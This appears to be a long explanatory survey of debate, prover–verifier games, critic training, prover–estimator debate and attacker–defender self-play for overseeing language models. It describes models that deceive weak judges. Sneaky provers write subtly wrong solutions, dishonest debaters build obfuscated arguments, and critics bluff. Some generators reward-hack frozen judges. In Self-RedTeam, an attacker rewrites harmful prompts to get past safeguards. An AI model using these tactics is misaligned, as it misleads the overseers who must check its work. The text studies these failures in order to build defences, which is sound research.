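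Four cells can convey the answer almost perfectly, but the debate game did not lead the players to choose cells that did. On the whitened FashionMNIST images, generator accuracy in debate was 73.6%. When an honest agent instead chose the most convincing cells for the class that a classifier had assigned to the full image, the judge was right 96.8% of the time.

#### Quantilizers

The researchers used quantilizers to vary the agents' strength. A quantilizer ranks its options and picks at random from the best fraction q of them, so it is close to a perfect optimizer when q is small and chooses completely at random when q = 1.

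More generally, the random choice follows some trusted distribution $\gamma$, such as the actions a person might take. A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under that distribution, so for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\gamma}[c]$$

Suppose 1% of the 58,905 sets of cells mislead the judge. A consultant that chooses at random from the best 10% picks a misleading set at most 10% of the time, while one that always takes the best set might pick a misleading one every time. Choosing at random therefore limits reward hacking even if nobody knows which sets are misleading.

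In these experiments, the consultant named the class with the highest average score over its best sets, then showed the judge one of those sets at random. As q fell and the consultant grew stronger, its accuracy fell almost steadily on every dataset, by 3.1 points on MNIST and 22.8 on whitened MNIST. Accuracy in debate stayed roughly flat. Even at its most favourable strength, debate between equally strong players beat the consultant that used every set by only 2.9 points on whitened FashionMNIST, 1.9 on MNIST and less than one point on the other four datasets.

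The researchers conclude that the critic acted mostly as a regularizer, which stops an optimizer from going to extremes. It kept the generator away from the rare sets of cells that fool the judge, and choosing at random did this nearly as well. This benefit is smaller than the complexity argument in the 2018 paper implied.

The random consultant does well partly because the task uses images. Random parts of a picture usually contain some information about its subject, whereas random lines from a book rarely answer a particular question about it. Most important tasks may have no harmless random strategy, which would make a critic more valuable than it was here.

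#### Three ways to score the critic

With the frozen judge, the critic's only objective was to lower the judge's confidence in the generator's class. For the trained judges, the researchers compared this objective with two others that require the critic to name a class too. Let $p(a)$ be the judge's final probability for the generator's class and $p(b)$ its final probability for the critic's.

| Rule | When the critic names a class | Generator's score |
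| --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric | Never | $p(a)$ |
| Symmetric | Before any cells are shown | $p(a) - p(b)$ |
| Critic commits last | After all the cells are shown | $p(a) - \max_b p(b)$ |

Under the asymmetric rule, a critic loses nothing by criticizing, so it can lower the judge's confidence in a correct answer without offering a better one. The symmetric rule requires the critic to give an answer too, but it can name the same class as the generator. The score is then always zero, and neither player gains anything by showing useful cells.

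Under the third rule, the generator still has an incentive to show cells that lead the judge to give the highest probability to the class it named. Suppose the generator names 3. If the judge ends up giving 60% to 3 and 30% to 8, the critic's best choice is also 3, and the score is 0. If the cells instead lead the judge to give 60% to 8 and 30% to 3, the critic names 8 and the generator scores −0.3.

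#### Judges that learned during the game

To train a judge, the researchers had the agents search for their best play against it, then adjusted the judge slightly towards the true class of each image. They repeated this after each update, so the judge always learned from evidence chosen to influence its current version. The agents have no weights and only recompute their best play, which rules out the cycling that can occur when two models learn at once.

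In the main comparison, the judge could see which class the generator had named. Every condition had a search budget of 1,296 judge evaluations per image, so the agents no longer played perfectly. The table shows generator accuracy.

| | MNIST, two turns | MNIST, four turns | Whitened FashionMNIST, two turns | Whitened FashionMNIST, four turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric | 93.4% | 88.9% | 75.4% | 65.5% |
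| Symmetric | 94.0% | 88.3% | 76.2% | 67.5% |
| Critic commits last | 94.1% | 88.8% | 75.5% | 66.8% |

The consultant, which has only one turn, scored 94.4% on MNIST and 75.5% on whitened FashionMNIST. Training the judge had removed most of the weaknesses that consultants exploited, along with the critic's advantage. The researchers have no clear explanation for the lower scores with four turns, but the agents may have searched less thoroughly because the budget allowed them to consider only six cells at each turn.

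The judge learned to accept the generator's claim nearly every time. This is reasonable if the judge still gives a low score to false claims that the cells expose, because the generator then usually does best by naming the true class. Shuffling the cells so that the judge couldn't tell who had chosen each one made little difference.

In another version, the judge could not see the claims. Knowing which player had chosen each cell then raised the judge's accuracy on MNIST from 87.0% to 92.3% in two-turn debates under the asymmetric rule. Consultancy was still better, at 95.8%. Under the symmetric rule, judge accuracy fell to about 58%, no better than with random cells, because the players often named the same class and stopped showing useful evidence.

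The agents could only point at parts of an image, so the researchers also tried a very simple form of argument, in which the agents sent the judge one bit with each cell. The bits had no meaning at the start, and the judge could learn to interpret them in any way. The agents mostly used them to repeat the generator's claim, and accuracy hardly changed.

These results count against debate only for judges that lack information. A judge with unlimited computing power but only four cells could work out every argument about them on its own. Arguments should be more useful to a judge that has all the information but cannot do the reasoning, such as a weak model reading a mathematical proof.

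In one discarded design, the judge was trained to predict whether the generator's claim was correct, rather than to name the class. The judge's training error fell steadily, but in ten of thirteen runs the generator's accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance level. This probably happened because, once nearly all the claims are false, a judge can be right almost every time by rejecting everything, and the generator is then no longer rewarded for correct claims. When answers are open-ended, the judge cannot choose from a fixed list of classes, so it needs another safeguard against this failure, such as training on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.

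### Prover–verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) took this approach with language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They wanted the generator (their "prover") to write solutions that a much weaker judge (their "verifier") could check, and hoped that people would also find them easier to check. The problems were grade-school mathematics with known answers.

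A single model plays both a helpful generator, which tries to write correct solutions that the judge accepts, and a sneaky generator, which tries to get wrong solutions accepted. The judge reads one solution at a time, so the two generators never respond to each other. The sneaky generator's main purpose is to show the judge which wrong solutions it accepts.

Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the judge in the main runs had used about a thousandth of the generator's computing power in its initial training. Each round has two phases:

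1. The judge learns to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. The solutions come from the original model and the generators of all the previous rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong ones from each.
2. The judge is frozen while the generator learns to convince it, playing each role half the time.

Both models then return to their original weights, and the next round begins with the new solutions added to the judge's training data. A trick that worked in one round should therefore fail in the next. The judge and the generator train on different problems, so the judge cannot succeed by memorizing answers.

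#### The rewards

The judge gives each solution $z$ to a problem $x$ a score $V(x,z)$. For a correct solution $z_c$ and a wrong one $z_w$ to the same problem, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(V(x,z_c) - V(x,z_w)\big)$$

together with a small term that keeps the scores near zero. The loss is low when the correct solution scores well above the wrong one.

The generator's reward depends on how far a solution's score is above the average for its batch. Calling this difference $V'$, the reward is

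$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer does not suit the role} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A correct answer suits the helpful role and a wrong answer suits the sneaky one. Suppose that four solutions receive scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. The rewards would be:

| Solution | Score | $V'$ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
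| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful generator gets no reward for the third solution, even though the solution is correct, because it failed to convince the judge. Withholding the reward probably makes solutions clearer, but it may also make them less accurate.

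Kirchner and colleagues also tried a more obvious reward, equal to the judge's score when the answer suits the generator's role and a fixed penalty otherwise, but it worked less well. The helpful and sneaky generators seem to have quickly developed different styles, so the judge could learn to recognise which generator wrote a solution instead of whether it was correct. A small classifier could tell the two apart throughout training with this reward, whereas with the first reward it could do so easily in the early rounds but hardly at all by the last.

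#### What happened over the rounds

The helpful generator became more accurate over the rounds, and the sneaky one needed more and more training to fool the judge. To check that the judge had improved, the researchers trained new attackers that only played the sneaky role. After the first round, a judge with a hundredth of the generator's computing power resisted these attackers for as long as the researchers trained them. The attackers could still fool a smaller judge, with a thousandth of the generator's computing power, for several more rounds.

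The sneaky solutions also became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. An early sneaky solution had Shawna's age right but gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The later solution's arithmetic is all correct, and a hurried reader could easily miss the mistake.

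A judge with a ten-thousandth of the generator's computing power was too weak, and the generator started writing nonsense. A judge as large as the generator did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the sneaky generator could easily predict its mistakes. The researchers note that poorly chosen training settings might explain both failures.

#### Could people check the solutions?

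For comparison, the researchers trained a generator only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving the same problem and eventually became almost unreadable.

They then gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. The participants saw balanced numbers of correct and wrong solutions and did not learn whether their judgments were right. They became slower and less accurate on solutions from the generator trained only for correctness. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), participants made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones.

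People checked the helpful generator's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they could check them about as well as the original model's, although the helpful generator solved many more problems. This is encouraging because the training used no human judgments. Training with a judge far weaker than any person still led the generator to write solutions that people could follow.

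The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. People seemed to find those from later rounds harder to catch, but this was a pilot with ten participants, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. The main test also had a 45-second limit, so it partly measured how quickly people can read a solution. Someone with an hour might care less about clear presentation and more about whether the argument contains every necessary step.

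#### The cost in accuracy

The helpful generator was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, and OpenAI reports that it improved about half as much. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They suggest it arises because the model has to use the same text both to work out the answer and to explain it to the judge, so they propose using one model to solve problems and another to explain the solutions.

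Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tested this idea with smaller models. They first trained a solver for correctness and froze it. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions without changing the answers, so that a weak judge could check them. A sneaky version of the translator received the true answer and wrote convincing arguments for a different one.

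| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy is almost the same as the solver's by design. It matters more whether the translator made solutions easier to check, but Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They only observed that the rewritten solutions were generally shorter and better organized. Their ordinary game also did far worse than OpenAI's, which reached about 60%, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone. They acknowledge that their version did not let the generator reason before writing its proof, which could explain much of the gap between the two games.

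When the solver is wrong, the translator must keep the wrong answer, but training penalises it for making that answer convincing. Ideally, it would write an honest explanation in which the judge could see the mistake. Another drawback of a separate explanation is that it may be a good argument for the answer without describing how the solver reached it.

### Training critics to find errors

Researchers mostly use prover–verifier games to get a better generator, but they can also use a sneaky generator to train a better critic. In *SPC* ("Self-Play Critic"), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model insert errors into mathematical solutions and another look for them. The critic decides whether a single step is correct, so here it is also the judge.

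The sneaky generator receives a correct step from a solution and rewrites it to contain a mistake. To check that the mistake matters, another model tries several times to finish the solution from the original step and from the altered one. The critic examines the altered step only if that model reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version. If the critic finds the error, it earns +1 and the sneaky generator earns −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.

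Checking that each mistake matters turned out to be essential. Before any adversarial training, 21.5% of the sneaky generator's altered steps passed this check. The share rose to 33.6% over the rounds when Chen and colleagues included failed attempts in the generator's training, but fell to 12.1% when they left them out.

On ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people have labelled the errors, the critic's score rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after one round and to 77.7% after two. The score averages the critic's accuracy on correct and on wrong steps, so guessing would give 50%. A reasoning model of the same size, which supplied the critic's first examples, scored 75.2% without adversarial training. Most of the rise therefore brought the critic level with that model, though the critic writes much shorter critiques.

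The second round worked only because the researchers changed which critic they paired with the sneaky generator. At first, they matched the sneaky generator from round one with the critic from round one. The generator fooled this critic in only 13.2% of cases, and training on these games lowered the critic's score from 76.8% to 72.0%. They then matched the same generator with the earlier critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, and the score rose. They suspect that the critic had little left to learn from the one-sided games and that training on them led it to overfit.

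The critic also helped other models solve problems. Each model wrote its solution one step at a time and tried again whenever the critic rejected a step. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on 500 competition problems from 78.0% to 83.0%. A majority vote over five solutions did almost as well, at 82.0%, and combining the two methods gave 85.2%.

The method still needs human labels for individual steps at the start, although Chen and colleagues present it as a way to avoid labelling steps by hand. The critic first trained on about 21,800 critiques that the researchers had checked against human labels, and the sneaky generator also learned from labelled pairs of steps. Later rounds need only the final answer to each problem. The test is also imperfect, because a model may recover from a real error or fail after a step that is true but confusing.

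#### Letting the critic choose what to check

Long writing tasks usually have no single correct answer, but individual parts of the text may be checkable. A biography might contain dozens of factual claims, and checking all of them in every draft would be a lot of work. In *RLAC* (2025), short for "Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic", a critic picks the requirement that an output is most likely to fail, and an external check determines whether the output meets it. The generator learns to avoid errors the critic could find, while the critic learns where the generator makes mistakes.

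*RLAC* reports that its method outperformed competing methods on factual writing and programming while needing far less checking. Training the critic was important to these results.

This critic has much less opportunity to bluff than the one in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. If it labels a true sentence false, the external check will expose the error. The method therefore avoids the worst problem with judged debate, but it needs a reliable check for whatever the critic chooses. Such checks exist for whether a program passes a test or whether someone was born in 1912, but not for whether a biography is fair to its subject.

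### Labels when nobody knows the answer

Each method so far relies on some source of truth during training:

| Method | Source of truth | What the developer keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image debates with a trained judge | The true class of every image | The generator's choice of class |
| Prover–verifier games | The final answer to every problem | A generator whose solutions are easier to check, and a more robust judge |
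| SPC | Human labels for steps at first, then final answers | A critic |
| RLAC | An external check of one requirement at a time | A generator |

Radhakrishnan suggests going further by training a judge on questions with known answers and then using it on questions without them. Kirchner and colleagues hope that clear writing might carry over to other subjects, especially after training on many of them, but they used only one dataset and did not test this. On the questions without known answers, the judge would face new kinds of arguments and could not learn from its mistakes about them, so it would again be frozen while the debaters kept learning.

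Another way is to train the judge to tell who wrote a text. The developer always knows the answer, so nobody has to label new examples by hand. In generative adversarial networks, a method that became well known for producing images, a discriminator learns to tell real examples from generated ones, and the generator learns to fool it. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) applies this to language models, using human demonstrations as the real examples. The discriminator can pick up qualities that nobody specified, such as a natural way of explaining a solution, and it keeps learning as the generator changes.

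A text can resemble good human work and still be wrong, so *Right in the Right Way* combines the discriminator with a reward for verifiably correct answers. Some related methods rely on the discriminator alone. RARO, which Cai and Provilkov introduced in 2025, trains one model to act as both reasoner and critic, using demonstrations instead of checking the answers. This makes training possible on many more tasks, but if the generator found a better answer than the human expert's, that answer would differ from the demonstrations and the discriminator could penalise it.

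Training can also drop the contest between models. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), the critic writes several critiques of the same draft, and the generator revises the draft in response to each. The critic's reward depends on whether its criticism was valid, whether the generator followed it, and whether the revision fixed the problem and stayed faithful. The generator and the critic take turns learning, so the critic's advice keeps up with the generator's weaknesses.

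This critic gains nothing by attacking a good draft just to lower its score, which removes the incentive that made the critics in judged debates bluff. But a scoring system still has to decide whether the critique was valid and whether the revision improved the draft. If it makes systematic errors, the critic and the generator can both score higher by exploiting them, and neither benefits from exposing the other.

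## Prover–estimator debate and a training run that did not learn

A critic can only expose an error it can find. The 2018 proposal avoided this problem by assuming debaters of unlimited ability, but real models have limits that a dishonest debater can exploit.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem they found while testing debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often split a false claim into many steps so that only a few were wrong and neither side knew which. They called this an obfuscated argument.

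Suppose the question is whether 8,633 is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime and offers three subclaims: it has no factor from 2 to 31, none from 32 to 62, and none from 63 to 92. Together these would prove the claim, since a number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, here about 92.9. The third subclaim is false because 89 is a factor (8,633 = 89 × 97).

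Anyone can find this mistake with a little division. But if the number were the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, no known method could find those primes in a practical amount of time. Both debaters would know that one subclaim was false, but the honest one could only guess which. With three subclaims in each of six rounds, guessing would find the error in one debate out of 729.

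The honest debater could instead present a proof that the quick test is reliable, but the dishonest debater can reply that this proof must also contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists it is wrong but can't say where. Checking a few random steps doesn't help much, because nearly every step of the dishonest argument is correct, as is every step of the honest one.

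Barnes and Christiano did not expect prime numbers to cause trouble in practice, since the honest debater might convince the judge that errors in the proof would be easier to find than the factors. But they constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. To build such an argument, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater uses this claim as a step and defends it in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the answer.

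Honest arguments in these debates looked similar. Two had about 30 steps each, with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement over any final step was between roughly 100% and 96%, a difference so small that a lay judge can hardly settle it. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear how well the trick works against a new opponent.

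They concluded that debate can be trusted for two kinds of argument: those short enough that a random search would find an error, and those robust enough that only many errors could overturn them.

### Writing everything out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids the problem by not splitting claims. The generator writes out its whole reasoning in steps that a person could check, the critic points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the task, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the solution is. Both limits hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

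The critic can go through every step, so it can find any error. But a capable model may reach its answer by a short route that no person could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a version a person could check may be far too long for the model to write.

The guarantee also covers only the verdict. When human judgments are uncertain, the generator states a probability for each step, and the judge tolerates small errors. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can use this leeway to pass other information to the judge while still winning, and that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

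### How prover–estimator debate works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims, but no longer requires anyone to find the error for the honest side. The generator (called the "prover" in the paper) proposes the subclaims. An estimator replaces the critic and only has to state how likely the subclaims are to be true.

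1. The generator answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The generator earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more the estimator agrees with it.
2. The generator states whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. An agreed rule, such as "all of them must hold" or "most of them must hold", turns these into a new probability for the claim.
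4. The generator gains if the probability moved in the direction it named and loses if it moved the other way.
5. The generator picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it, starting from the probability that the estimator has just given it.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true, and this verdict replaces the estimator's new probability.

The generator's average reward in a round is

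$$R_k = \frac{s_k\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}})}{\rho^{k}}$$

where $k$ is the number of rounds left, $s_k$ is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", and $\rho$ is a constant greater than 1, so later rounds count for more. The reward in step 1 is the probability the estimator gives to the generator's answer, divided by $\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of times the players split a claim. The estimator loses whatever the generator gains.

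Suppose the generator makes a false claim and splits it into ten subclaims that must all hold. One is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator gives the original claim a probability of zero and says that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. The second statement also implies a probability of zero for the original claim, so the generator earns nothing from comparing the two. Each subclaim has a 90% probability of being true. Whichever one the generator picks, saying "too low" gains it 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses it 0.9 otherwise, which averages to zero. The dishonest generator therefore gains nothing on average, even though nobody has located the error.

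This works only because the estimator describes the subclaims jointly. If it treated them as independent, ten probabilities of 90% would imply a 35% chance that all ten hold, and the generator could exploit the increase from 0 to 35%.

### Why arguments have to be stable

An honest generator must also be able to win. Suppose six of nine studies support a drug, and the generator correctly claims that most of them do. Let $\rho$ be 3, with one split before the judge decides. The estimator first gives the claim a probability of 40%, so the generator earns 0.4/9 ≈ 0.044 in step 1 and then says that 40% is too low.

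If the estimator now gives accurate probabilities for the studies, the claim's probability rises to 100%, and the generator earns 0.6/3 = 0.2. To keep the claim at 40%, the estimator has to cast doubt on the studies. Two of the six would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so it could assign a 60% probability to two of them, chosen at random, being flawed. Each supporting study then has an 80% chance of being sound. The generator picks one, the judge confirms it, and the generator again earns 0.2. The generator's total is 0.244 in both cases. If the estimator had given 100% from the start, the generator would have earned only 0.111, so the estimator gains nothing by lying.

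With 50 supporting studies out of 99, a single flawed study would overturn the majority. The estimator could then keep the claim's probability at 40% by giving each supporting study a probability of 98.8%. The generator would earn 0.012 for exposing one of these errors and 0.056 in total. With the same $\rho$, the estimator would do better by lying.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. A split is $\rho$-stable if errors of at most $\varepsilon$ in the probability of each subclaim can change the probability of the original claim by at most $\rho\varepsilon$. An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and they corrected it in a revision of July 2026. For simple rules, the smallest possible $\rho$ is the number of supporting subclaims divided by the number of errors needed to overturn the claim:

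| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Smallest $\rho$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of 9 studies, 6 in favour | 2 of 6 | 3 |
| Majority of 99 studies, 66 in favour | 17 of 66 | 3.9 |
| Ten steps that must all hold | 1 of 10 | 10 |
| Majority of 99 studies, 50 in favour | 1 of 50 | 50 |

Mathematical proofs do poorly by this measure because one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might have debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, so that a computer can check them, and reserve prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

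### What the theorem guarantees

The first guarantee is completeness. If the generator can split a claim stably at every level and correctly answer every subclaim, it earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average by being honest, however powerful the estimator is.

Soundness limits what a dishonest generator can earn. For every strategy the generator might follow, there is an estimator that keeps its average reward to at most

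$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $P(\text{correct})$ is the share of questions that the generator answers correctly and $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. Soundness doesn't depend on stability. An honest generator may lose with a true but delicate argument, but obfuscation should not make a false one profitable.

The estimator's computation is comparable to the generator's only when there are few subclaims. The bound includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

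Brown-Cohen and colleagues use these guarantees to show that the generator answers almost all questions correctly at a Stackelberg equilibrium, provided that it can produce stable splits and answer the subclaims. In such an equilibrium, one player (here the generator) commits to a strategy, knowing that the other will respond as well as it can. To approximate this in training, they recommend updating the estimator several times for each generator update.

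None of this shows that training will reach the equilibrium. The proof establishes that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to find one. It builds the estimator by gradient descent, and every step uses the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. The reward for honesty can also be tiny. With $\rho = 4$ and five splits, the guaranteed minimum is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can add or subtract almost 1.

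### Training both roles

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play a version of this game on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The generator and the estimator started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and Guan and Hou also tried models with three and eight billion. The judge was a commercial model (GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0), which checked each final subclaim several times and took a majority vote.

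They trained the estimator to minimise its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the truth:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to subclaim $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the judge considers it true and 0 otherwise. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The score rewards reporting uncertainty accurately. If a subclaim has a 70% chance of being true, stating 70% scores 0.21 on average, while stating 50% or 90% scores 0.25.

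The training run used GRPO to update the estimator in every iteration and the generator in every fifth iteration. The generator earned reward for finding subclaims the estimator got wrong and for producing splits that led to the correct answer. A penalty discouraged it from moving far from the starting model.

Neither model learned much. The small estimator's Brier score varied a little less than without training, but it didn't steadily improve, and its accuracy hovered around 60%. If 60% of the subclaims were true, an estimator that called everything true would be just as accurate. The generator's average reward was mostly negative, and its policy hardly moved from the starting model. Guan and Hou think a frozen generator would have behaved much the same. With the larger models, the Brier score still fluctuated heavily and the generator's reward stayed near zero.

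In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the next was not directly related to the first. The estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 50%, although it could read the story.

### Was the failure structural?

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure was structural, rather than due to scale or implementation. They argue that incentives that favour honesty at equilibrium do not reliably give gradient-based training a signal it can learn from. This is a reasonable warning, since the theorem does not guarantee such a signal, but their experiment gives little evidence that this is why the training failed.

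If the incentives had pushed training in the wrong direction, one would expect the models to have learned something undesirable, as the generator did in Google DeepMind's runs without a critic. Guan and Hou's abstract describes agents converging on strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that their generator barely changed. They planned to compare the trained system with a model that answers directly and with ordinary recursive debate, but they report no results for either comparison and no accuracy on held-out questions.

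Their explanation fits the estimator's failure even less well. The estimator was learning to predict labels, which is ordinary supervised learning and requires no equilibrium. If it couldn't do that, the most likely causes are unreliable labels, incoherent subclaims or a model too weak to judge them. An estimator that can't tell whether a subclaim is true should give a probability near 50%, because the Brier score rewards that.

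The generator also had very little training. It was updated once every five iterations, or about 20 times in a run of 100, and was penalized for changing. The eight-billion-parameter model ran for 120 iterations over four days, so on the same schedule it had about 24 updates. That is too few to treat the larger models' failure as evidence that scale doesn't matter.

The experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions either. Completeness applies to a generator that can split claims into relevant subclaims and answer them, which this one could not do. Soundness would predict a low reward for a generator without that ability, and this is roughly what Guan and Hou observed. The comparison is loose, however, because they changed the game. In the original, the estimator loses exactly what the generator gains, and human judgment enters only in the last round. In their version, the estimator learned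 from the judge's labels and was scored on each subclaim separately, so it had no incentive to represent facts such as "exactly one of these ten subclaims is false".

Guan and Hou list several of these problems as limitations, including the small models, the shallow debates and the lack of direct training in how to split a claim. They also did not measure obfuscation, so it is unclear from these runs whether the protocol prevents it.

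The models most likely did not learn because reinforcement learning started before either could do its job. Arnesen, Rein and Michael's debater, also an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on QuALITY, did improve. Its task was easier, but it had also learned to imitate debate speeches before reinforcement learning, whereas Guan and Hou started reinforcement learning with a general-purpose model.

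They propose working in stages next time. They would first check that the judge's labels are consistent, then collect coherent subclaims, train the estimator on those, and only then let the two models compete. This would also test their explanation that the problem is a structural mismatch. The case for it would be much stronger if an estimator that gave good probabilities on fixed subclaims got worse once the generator began to adapt, or if the generator's reward rose while its answers became less accurate.

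### A game that may be easier to train

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The generator splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The critic can then either win the debate at once by showing that the split is too sensitive to small errors, or choose a subclaim to examine further.

The critic doesn't need to know where the error is. Suppose the generator says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support its claim, but at most half do. At least a sixth of all the papers are then misdescribed, so a critic that picks at random from those listed as supportive has at least a 1 in 4 chance of choosing a false subclaim. If the generator says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, random checks would rarely find the error, but the critic can win by pointing out how fragile the argument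 is. Li and colleagues extend this to other rules by calculating how often the critic should pick each subclaim.

In this game, honesty is a dominant strategy for both players, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. This guarantee holds for each individual question, whereas prover–estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average. Li and colleagues state that dominant strategies are much easier to train for in practice. The claim is plausible, because the critic would not need a new best response every time the generator changed, but they did not train any models.

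The new rules would not have made Guan and Hou's generator succeed, because it would still have had to split claims coherently. The training signal would also remain sparse. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, the critic may catch a lie in only one debate in 1,024. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only for verdicts on individual claims. Training on deep debates will therefore need either very stable arguments or some further assumption about how people judge.

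## Training an attacker and a defender together

In an attacker–defender game, one model tries to make the other misbehave, and a classifier or fixed rule scores the result. Neither model argues a case, so the scorer only has to recognise misbehaviour, which can be as simple as checking whether a model revealed a secret number.

Developers already do something similar in stages. People or models look for attacks, which is called red-teaming, and the developer then trains the model to resist the attacks they found. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, argue that this keeps the defender always behind, because it only learns from attacks on earlier versions of itself. Their method, Self-RedTeam, trains the attacker and the defender at the same time.

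### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses a single model as both attacker and defender. Each round starts from a seed prompt, either a harmful request or a harmless one that looks similar to a harmful one. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful seed to get past the defender's safeguards, or a harmless seed to look suspicious. As the defender, it answers the rewritten prompt. The model reasons in both roles, but neither role sees the other's reasoning.

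A classifier called WildGuard then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal. One part of the defender's reward depends on giving a harmless response, and the other on refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the exact opposite. If each part is worth 1, the possible outcomes are:

| Prompt | Response | Defender | Attacker |
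| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that refused everything would average 1, while one that could tell them apart would average 2. The last row shows that a harmful answer to a harmless prompt scores no lower than a needless refusal unless the harm part has more weight than the refusal part.

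The attacker earns a further reward when its version of the prompt stays in the same category as the seed, harmful or harmless. Otherwise it could win by turning every harmless prompt into a harmful one. Half of the seeds also go to the defender unchanged, so it practises on ordinary requests. Because one model learns from two opposed rewards, Liu and colleagues normalise the advantages separately for each role, which they found critical.

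### What the equilibrium guarantees

In the idealised game, the attacker's policy $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $x$ and the defender's policy $\pi_D$ writes a response $y$. The reward $r$ is −1 for an unsafe response and at least 0 for a safe one. The attacker tries to minimise the average reward and the defender to maximise it:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

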